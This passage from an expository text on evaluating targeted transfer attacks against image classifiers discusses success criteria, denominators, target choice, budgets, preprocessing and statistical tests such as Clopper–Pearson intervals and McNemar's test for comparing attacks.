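Liu and colleagues submitted targeted adversarial images to Clarifai, a commercial labelling service. Only 2% of the images made on VGG-16 got a label close to the target. They also submitted 100 images made using all the networks except ResNet-152. Clarifai gave 76% of these labels unrelated to their true content, and gave 18% a label close to the target. On ResNet-152, the same 100 images had a targeted success rate of 38% by top-1 and 87% by top-5, so neither rate on an ImageNet network predicted the Clarifai result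 well.

Clarifai uses different labels from ImageNet, so a person has to decide which ones count as close to the target. Its labels for a pug with the target "sea lion" included "sea seal" and "ocean", and those for a viaduct with the target "window screen" included "window" and "wall". For a water buffalo with the target "rugby ball", they included "pastime" and "print". Liu and colleagues printed five labels per image, sorted first by how rare they were across all the images and then by Clarifai's confidence, so the first label listed is not necessarily the one with the highest confidence.

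Zhao and colleagues ran a similar test on Google Cloud Vision in 2020, with a more explicit rule for counting successes. The service returns at most ten labels, each with a confidence score of at least 50%. Several labels can have high scores at once because the scores are not probabilities and do not add up to one. Zhao and colleagues therefore counted a targeted attack as successful if the target appeared anywhere in the list, and an untargeted one if the true class was missing from it. They treated labels with similar meanings as the same class.

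They used 100 images that the service had originally labelled correctly, and attacked ResNet-50, DenseNet-121, VGG-16 and Inception-v3 together for 300 rounds.

| Loss | Target in the list | True class missing from the list |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 7% | 51% |
| Po+Trip | 8% | 44% |
| Logit | 18% | 51% |

The logit loss put the target class in the top five more than twice as often as cross-entropy did. Both losses removed the true class equally often, so an untargeted score alone would not have shown the difference.

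This criterion is looser than top-5 because the list can have ten entries, but stricter because a label needs a confidence of at least 50% to appear. An ImageNet classifier's top five always includes five classes, however improbable the lower ones are. A top-5 rate on ImageNet is therefore only a rough substitute for a test on a service that uses a confidence threshold, even if the application acts on every label.

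### Target rank and target probability

Researchers can report the target class's rank and probability instead of counting successes at a fixed $k$. Zhao and colleagues plotted both over the course of an attack, on the surrogate and the victim. Such plots can show progress long before the target class ranks first.

A few images with very poor ranks can dominate the mean rank, so the median is more stable. Plotting $S_k$ for every $k$ from 1 to 1,000 shows the full distribution of ranks and removes the need to justify five as the cutoff. The same plot for the unaltered images would give the clean baseline at every $k$.

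Zhang, McDonagh and colleagues use rank differently, to choose among generated images. Their method can sample several candidates and discard those that fail, but under a top-1 criterion it may have to discard most of them. They therefore sort the candidates by how highly the classifier ranks the target class. In one version, they break ties by choosing the candidate with the lowest target probability, which helps to avoid images that have drifted from the original subject.

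Probability adds information about how far ahead or behind the target is. If the target is at rank $r$, then $r$ classes, including the target, have a probability at least as high as the target's. Since all the probabilities add up to one,

$$p_t\le \frac{1}{r}$$

A target in fifth place has a probability of at most 20%, and possibly only 0.001%. First place doesn't guarantee a high probability either. Top-1 success counts two of Jiang and colleagues' attacks on ResNet-50 equally, although the model gave the target class, "ambulance", a probability of 11.47% for a picture of a dog and 97.80% for a picture of a cat.

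The first of these images also shows how fragile a top-1 success can be. When Jiang and colleagues painted the visible carrier white, the probability of "ambulance" fell to 0.75% and its rank to 10. They repeated this on 1,163 CRA images, and the target's logit fell on 98.3% of them. Yet of the 1,130 attacks that had put the target first, only 52.8% lost first place. Measuring only top-1 success would therefore miss the effect on nearly half of those images.

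Probabilities are harder to compare between victims than ranks are. Suppose a victim gives "golden retriever", "Labrador retriever" and "teapot" logits of 10, 9 and 8, and all other classes have negligible probabilities. Softmax then gives "teapot" a probability of 9.0%. If a second victim's logits are all twice as large, the ranking is the same but the probability of "teapot" is 1.6%. An average of target probabilities over several victims therefore depends partly on how confident each network tends to be, which has nothing to do with the attack. Ranks avoid this problem but don't show how far apart the classes' scores are, so it is most useful to report both measures, separately for each victim.

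## What else must a report state for its success rate to be comparable?

The logit attack from ResNet-50 to VGG-16 has a top-1 success rate of 62.7% in the tests by Zhao and colleagues but only 22.8% in the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, although both used the same images, perturbation budget and number of iterations. The papers differ in image size (299 against 224 pixels a side) and step size (2/255 against 1.6/255), but Zhao and colleagues found that step size made little difference. The success rate on the surrogate itself, which many papers leave out, is the best clue to the gap. It was only 57.2% in the benchmark, so part of the gap arose before the images were tested on another network.

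### Which images go in the denominator

Wang and colleagues compute the success rate over all attacked images, including those that the victim already misclassified. Other researchers first discard the images that the networks get wrong. *Perturbing Across the Feature Hierarchy*, by Inkawhich and colleagues, does this separately for each pair of networks, so its results for VGG-16 and ResNet-152 come from different sets of images. *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly*, by Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), uses a single set of 5,000 images that all ten of its networks classified correctly.

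The weakest network largely determines which images such a filter keeps. In *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet*, Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues (2021) kept only the images that seven networks all classified correctly. Two of the seven, AlexNet and SqueezeNet, are old and relatively inaccurate. This left 19,025 of the 50,000 validation images, probably the clearer photographs. Adding an eighth network would shrink the set again and change the earlier rates. Partly for this reason, Li and colleagues report the victim networks' accuracy on attacked images instead of a success rate, but accuracy doesn't measure how often those networks ranked the target class first.

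A third option is to divide by the number of attacks that succeeded on the surrogate, as in the fooling rate of Gu and colleagues. Ozbulak and colleagues use an even stricter definition of targeted transfer, which requires both networks to classify the original image correctly and assign the altered image to the chosen class.

Suppose two attacks, P and Q, each alter the same 1,000 images, and both the surrogate and the victim classify 700 of the originals correctly. These invented results show how the denominator affects the comparison:

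| | Attack P | Attack Q |
|---|---|---|
| Successes on the surrogate | 950 | 500 |
| Successes on the victim | 60 | 48 |
| Successes on both networks | 58 | 46 |
| Victim successes among the 700 images | 37 | 34 |
| Rate over all images | 60/1,000 = 6.0% | 48/1,000 = 4.8% |
| Rate over images both networks classify correctly | 37/700 = 5.3% | 34/700 = 4.9% |
| Rate over surrogate successes | 58/950 = 6.1% | 46/500 = 9.2% |

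P is higher on the first two rates, but Q is higher on the third because that rate's denominator excludes the half of Q's attacks that failed on the surrogate.

The same reversal could occur with published results. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, DeCoWA reaches the target class on VGG-16 for 20.7% of images and IDAA, an attack that mixes local regions of the altered images, for 19.4%. On the surrogate, DeCoWA succeeds for 100% of images and IDAA for 34.3%. Counting only the images that succeed on the surrogate would leave DeCoWA at 20.7% but could raise IDAA to 57%, if every image that succeeds on VGG-16 also succeeds on the surrogate.

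The third denominator, which counts only images that succeeded on the surrogate, can make sense because an attacker can test each image there and discard the failures before submitting any. But an attacker who needs one particular photograph misclassified can't discard it. A paper can cover both cases by reporting the success rate over all attacked images, along with how many succeeded on the surrogate and how many succeeded on both networks.

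### Which class the attacker aims for

A random target can be close to the true class. Ozbulak and colleagues count 130 canine classes in ImageNet, so a random target for a photograph of a dog is another canine about 13% of the time. Liu and colleagues avoided this by choosing distant targets by hand, but other researchers need the list of choices to repeat the test. Each competition image comes with a target label, which makes results easier to reproduce.

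Near targets are much easier to hit than far ones. Ozbulak and colleagues collected 289,244 altered images that made a network other than the surrogate give a wrong answer. They report that 71% of these answers were among the network's top five classes for the original photograph. (The count they print, 215,717, would be 74.6%.) Every original was correctly classified, so those answers could only be the classes ranked second to fifth. On average, each of those four classes received about 18% of the errors, while each of the remaining 995 received about 0.03%. The attacks were untargeted and had a large budget, up to 38/255 for one of the two, so these figures show where errors tend to go without a strong push toward a distant class, not how often a chosen class would come first.

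Zhao and colleagues tested the effect on targeted attacks directly by choosing each target according to its rank for the original image. The table gives top-1 success:

| Target's rank for the original image | Cross-entropy | Po+Trip | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2nd | 89.9% | 82.6% | 83.8% |
| 10th | 76.7% | 77.6% | 81.3% |
| 200th | 49.7% | 58.4% | 75.0% |
| 500th | 43.1% | 53.6% | 71.0% |
| 800th | 37.0% | 49.1% | 65.1% |
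| 1,000th | 25.1% | 38.2% | 52.8% |

Cross-entropy has the highest success rate when the target is the second-ranked class and the lowest when the target is ranked tenth or lower. A paper that tested only second-ranked targets would therefore recommend the loss that does worst on most other targets. Random targets have a median rank of about 500, so their average success rate doesn't show how much harder the lowest-ranked classes are. Zhao and colleagues recommend adding these harder cases to the usual tests.

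Some attacks need a trained component for every target class, so testing all 1,000 takes a lot of computation. *Transferable Perturbations of Deep Feature Distributions* (Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues, 2020) therefore used ten randomly chosen classes, including "goose", "cannon" and "parachute", for most of its tests, then repeated the best settings with targets from all 1,000. Average success over two victim models fell from 34% to 30% with DenseNet-121 as the surrogate, and rose from 18% to 20% with ResNet-50. The researchers concluded that the ten classes were not special. However, the source images also changed, because the first tests used only photographs from the same ten classes.

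A success rate measured on ten target classes doesn't always hold for the others. In Zhao and colleagues' comparison with TTP, the logit attack's success rate on VGG-16 was about ten points higher with ten fixed targets than with the targets supplied for the images. A paper that uses a fixed list should name the classes and, if possible, report results for at least one attack on both the list and random targets.

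### Budget, rounds and computation

The perturbation budget can change which attack succeeds more often. On DenseNet-121, TTP led the logit attack by about four points at 16/255, but when Zhao and colleagues repeated the test at 8/255, the logit attack led by 44.5% to 37.5%. On VGG-16, TTP led by six points at the larger budget and tied at the smaller one. Zhao and colleagues suggest that TTP relies heavily on visible patterns of the target class, and a smaller budget leaves less room for these. Zheng and colleagues likewise found that several attacks aimed at a network's internal features need a larger budget to work well.

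Targeted attacks often need hundreds of rounds, so a single result after 20 may describe an unfinished attack. Zhao and colleagues cite an earlier guideline that lists limiting the rounds without checking convergence as a common mistake. Running every attack longer doesn't fully solve the problem, because Zheng and colleagues found that several momentum attacks got worse with extra rounds, which they attribute to accumulating too much of the old gradient. A plot of success against rounds would show whether an attack was still improving when it stopped or had started to get worse.

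Attacks that run for the same number of rounds can also differ in how much computation they use, because some compute one gradient per round and others ten or more. Wang and colleagues recommend reporting how much computation an attack uses. Li and colleagues were stricter in their comparison of image transformations and allowed every attack only one transformed copy per round.

Their comparison also shows why the choice of baseline matters. The best combination used random noise, resizing, shifting, dropping patches of the perturbation, and a form of momentum. It reduced the victims' average accuracy to 42.42%. Adding random scaling to this combination weakened the attack, raising accuracy to 43.12%, and adding Admix raised it to 44.11%. These attacks were untargeted and had a budget of 8/255, but in other settings too, a technique that improves plain I-FGSM may add nothing to a strong attack.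 A paper should therefore test it on both.

### What the victim receives

Many deployed classifiers resize and crop an image before classifying it. Li and colleagues found that earlier studies often skipped both steps or only resized the image. The standard procedure for a ResNet-50 victim is to resize the image to 256 by 256 pixels and keep the central 224 by 224.

One test used the same I-FGSM images with and without each victim's own preprocessing. The victims' average accuracy was 87.79% with it and 86.16% without it. Every victim had classified the original images correctly, so preprocessing lowered the attack's success rate from 13.8% to 12.2%, a relative drop of about 12%. The test covered only untargeted attacks at 8/255, and the effect on targeted attacks could be larger or smaller.

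The file format matters for a similar reason. During an attack, colour values are usually floating-point numbers, but an ordinary image file stores whole numbers from 0 to 255. Wang and colleagues recommend saving altered images as PNG or JPG files before testing them. PNG preserves the rounded values exactly. If the original values are whole numbers and the budget is 16, rounding can't push a value outside the budget. JPG compression changes the values again, which can weaken the perturbation or push it over the budget, so researchers who use JPG should measure the perturbation after saving.

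"ResNet-50" also doesn't identify a single set of weights. Wang and colleagues note that the newer ResNet weights in torchvision, a widely used software library, were trained with stronger data augmentation and are more robust, and they recommend using them. If they used the newer weights in their own tests, their surrogate was a different network from the one Zhao and colleagues attacked, which might explain part of the gap on VGG-16. Newer weights make a better test of current networks, but the results aren't comparable with older ones. A paper therefore needs to give the exact version of the weights for the surrogate and every victim.

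### Choosing settings on the victim

An attack that runs for 300 rounds produces 300 candidate images. If a researcher tests them all on the victim and reports only the best round, the success rate overstates what an attacker without access to the victim would achieve, because the victim's outputs helped to choose the image. Choosing the best round separately for each image inflates the rate even more, because an image then counts as a success if it works in any round.

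Ozbulak and colleagues ran each attack until the image became adversarial, and checked the images against their networks after every round. This suited their goal of collecting many misclassified images and studying the labels. But a success rate obtained this way would be too high as a measure of an attack without queries.

Choosing the best of several settings inflates the reported success rate when rates are low, even if the same setting is used for all images. Suppose ten settings all have a true success rate of 2%, and a researcher tests each on a separate set of 1,000 images. Chance alone gives each measured rate a standard deviation of 0.44 percentage points, and the best of the ten will average about 2.7%. If the researcher uses the same images for all ten, the results will tend to be correlated and the inflation will usually be smaller.

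In *Perturbing Across the Feature Hierarchy*, Inkawhich and colleagues searched for the best layers using images outside the final test, but the network that guided their choice also appears in the results as a victim. Using separate images reduces the bias in that network's result but doesn't remove it, because the settings may still suit that particular network. The results for the other victims don't have this problem, because the same layers were reused against them. Inkawhich and colleagues point out that an attacker could do the same by tuning an attack between two of their own networks before using it on a third.

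### How much a small count can show

Two successes in 100 attacks give a rate of 2%, but the true rate could easily be several times higher or lower. An exact 95% interval, also called a Clopper–Pearson interval, comes from the binomial distribution. If $X$ is the number of successes in $n$ attacks and the observed count is $k$, the limits $p_L$ and $p_U$ solve

$$P(X\ge k\mid p_L)=0.025,\qquad P(X\le k\mid p_U)=0.025$$

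For two successes in 100, the upper limit satisfies

$$(1-p)^{100}+100\,p\,(1-p)^{99}+4950\,p^2(1-p)^{98}=0.025$$

which gives 7.0%. The corresponding equation for the lower limit gives 0.24%. The common shortcut of adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives −0.7% to 4.7%, which includes impossible values and ends too low.

In the tests by Liu and colleagues, the target class was the top prediction for between zero and four of 100 images, depending on the pair of networks. The 95% confidence interval for four successes is 1.1% to 9.9%, which overlaps most of the interval for two. These counts are strong evidence that targeted transfer was rare, but they are too small to establish which pair did best.

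A count of zero still has an upper bound. After no successes in 1,000 attacks, the largest rate consistent with the result at the one-sided 95% level solves

$$(1-p)^{1000}=0.05$$

If an attack succeeds on none of 1,000 images, the one-sided 95% upper bound on its success rate is 0.30%, close to the rule of thumb $3/n$. The two-sided interval, which puts 2.5% in each tail, extends to 0.37%. Tables that print "0.0%" should also give the number of images, since zero successes in 100 images would be consistent with a rate of about 3%.

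The formula assumes that the attacks are independent. The 75,000 attacks behind each rate in *Perturbing Across the Feature Hierarchy* are not, because each image served for five targets and some images are easier to attack than others. With $n$ images, $m$ targets per image and a correlation $\rho$ between attacks on the same image, the variance of the success rate is

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{nm}\left[1+(m-1)\rho\right]$$

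For the paper's 57.9% success rate from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, the standard error is 0.18 percentage points if $\rho$ is 0 and 0.40 if $\rho$ is 1. Both are small, but the same design with 200 images would be less precise than 1,000 independent attacks.

Repeating a test on new images can check these calculations. Zheng and colleagues drew five random sets of 1,000 images, one per class, and found that the attacks' results varied little and their ranking stayed the same. In *Transferable Perturbations of Deep Feature Distributions*, Inkawhich and colleagues used four sets of 10,000 images and found that success rates had a standard deviation below one point. This fits the binomial formula, which predicts 0.5 points for a 30% rate with 10,000 images and 1.4 points with 1,000. One thousand images are enough to separate attacks that differ by ten points, but not to separate an attack that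 succeeds on one image from an attack that succeeds on three. These calculations don't cover the uncertainty from choosing a different victim or retraining the same one.

### Comparing two attacks on the same images

When two attacks use the same images and targets, their intervals can overlap even when the data are evidence that one succeeds more often. The intervals for P and Q in the invented example are 4.6% to 7.7% and 3.6% to 6.3%. A test that treats the two sets of results as independent gives a p-value of about 0.24. That test does not account for some images being easy for both attacks and most being hard for both.

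McNemar's test uses only the images on which the attacks disagree. Suppose both P and Q succeed on 40 images, only P on 20, only Q on 8, and neither on the other 932. If the attacks were equally good, each of the 28 disagreements would be equally likely to favour P or Q, like a coin toss. With $b$ disagreements in favour of one attack and $c$ in favour of the other, the exact two-sided p-value, capped at one, is

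$$p=2\sum_{i=0}^{\min(b,c)}\binom{b+c}{i}\left(\tfrac12\right)^{b+c}$$

For 20 and 8, this gives 0.036, which is moderate evidence that P is better on this victim.

Readers can't calculate the p-value from the totals alone. With 60 and 48 successes, the disagreements could be as few as 12 to 0 (p = 0.0005) or as many as 60 to 48 (p about 0.29). Publishing a file with the result for each image would let anyone run the test and let later researchers compare a new attack with the old one without rerunning the old one.

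The formula also sets a minimum of six disagreements for a difference to be significant at the 5% level. If all the disagreements favour one attack, five give a p-value of 0.063 and six give 0.031. An attack with no successes therefore can't be distinguished at that level from one with five, however many images the test used. On the adversarially trained victim in the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, 24 attacks have between zero and three successes in 1,000. The largest gap, three to zero, has a p-value of 0.25, so no two of these attacks can be ranked from their top-1 results.

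When counts are larger, the number of comparisons becomes a problem. Twenty-four attacks form 276 pairs, so testing every pair at a 5% significance threshold could produce up to about 14 false differences on average. Researchers can avoid most of these by choosing in advance the few comparisons that matter.

### When top-5 counts separate two attacks

Suppose attack P makes a transformer rank the target class first for four of 1,000 images, and attack Q does so for one. Even if Q's one success is among P's four, P alone succeeds on three images and Q alone on none, which gives a p-value of 0.25. P places the target in the top five for 31 images and Q for 12, with nine images in common. By this measure, P alone succeeds on 22 images and Q alone on three, and the p-value is about 0.0002. The top-5 counts show that P moves the target class into the top five more often, but not that it makes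 the victim choose that class more often.

The gain comes from having more disagreements. For larger counts, the test depends approximately on

$$z=\frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}}$$

If moving from top-1 to top-5 multiplies both $b$ and $c$ by $m$, $z$ grows by a factor of $\sqrt m$, as it would from testing $m$ times as many images. In the single-surrogate tests by Liu and colleagues, top-5 scoring gave 2.8 times as many targeted successes as top-1. If the disagreements between two attacks grew by the same factor, top-5 scoring on 1,000 images would be about as sensitive as top-1 scoring on 2,800.

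If an image's target class is in the top five before the attacks and remains there after each of them, the image raises both success rates but doesn't affect the paired test. A high clean baseline can make two attacks look successful without helping to separate them. On an adversarially trained victim, for example, P might have seven top-5 successes and Q six. If both counts include the same four images whose targets were in the top five from the start, the attacks can disagree on at most five others, three in P's favor and two in Q's, and top-5 scoring distinguishes them no better than top-1 scoring does.

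### Published recommendations and inferences

Published advice is mostly about how to run an attack, and less about how to count and compare the results. The next table separates published recommendations from those that follow from the calculations and examples here.

| Recommendation | Basis |
|---|---|
| Run attacks until success levels off | Published: Zhao and colleagues, and the guideline they cite |
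| Test low-ranked targets and more than one budget | Published: Zhao and colleagues |
| Use each victim's own preprocessing | Published: Li and colleagues |
| Test new techniques in combination with existing ones | Published: Li and colleagues |
| Save images in a standard format and report computational cost | Published: Wang and colleagues |
| Use the updated torchvision weights | Published: Wang and colleagues |
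| Compare attacks mainly within the same category | Published: Wang and colleagues |
| Consider how similar the wrong class is to the true one | Published, for untargeted attacks: Ozbulak and colleagues |
| Give the denominator and the surrogate's success count | Inference |
| Name the weights and the target classes | Inference |
| Choose settings without using the victims in the results | Inference |
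| Report clean baselines, exact intervals and paired tests | Inference |
| Report top-1 first, with top-5 as a supplement | Inference |

The advice to compare attacks within categories is the most debatable. Wang and colleagues reason that attacks of different kinds can work together, so comparing them directly may mislead. That is a good reason not to dismiss a technique because it does worse than one from another category. But someone choosing a single attack needs to know which does best for a given amount of computation, whatever its category. Both comparisons are useful if the paper reports how much computation each attack uses.

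### A model results table

The table below uses invented numbers to show how results for attack P could be reported. Its caption would list the settings: 1,000 images with none excluded, a random target for each image from the 999 wrong classes, a budget of 16/255, 300 rounds fixed in advance, PNG files, named weights, and each victim's own preprocessing. Each success cell gives the count, then the rate and its exact 95% interval. The last two columns give the number of unaltered images that already met each criterion.

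| Network | Top-1 success | Top-5 success | Clean top-1 | Clean top-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate (not a transfer result) | 950 (95.0%; 93.5–96.3%) | 985 (98.5%; 97.5–99.2%) | 0 | 4 |
| Convolutional victim | 60 (6.0%; 4.6–7.7%) | 140 (14.0%; 11.9–16.3%) | 0 | 3 |
| Transformer victim | 4 (0.4%; 0.1–1.0%) | 31 (3.1%; 2.1–4.4%) | 0 | 5 |
| Adversarially trained victim | 0 (0.0%; 0.0–0.4%) | 7 (0.7%; 0.3–1.4%) | 0 | 4 |

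The table has no average row because a mean over these three victims would mostly reflect the rate on the convolutional one. The surrogate's row shows that the attack succeeded on the surrogate itself, so the low rates on the transformer and the adversarially trained network are failures of transfer.

The top-5 counts for the convolutional and transformer victims are far above their clean baselines. On the adversarially trained victim, there were four successes before the attack and seven after it. If the original four are among the seven, the attack added three successes and lost none. A paired test of the original and altered images then gives a p-value of 0.25, so the 0.7% success rate is not good evidence that the attack had any effect.
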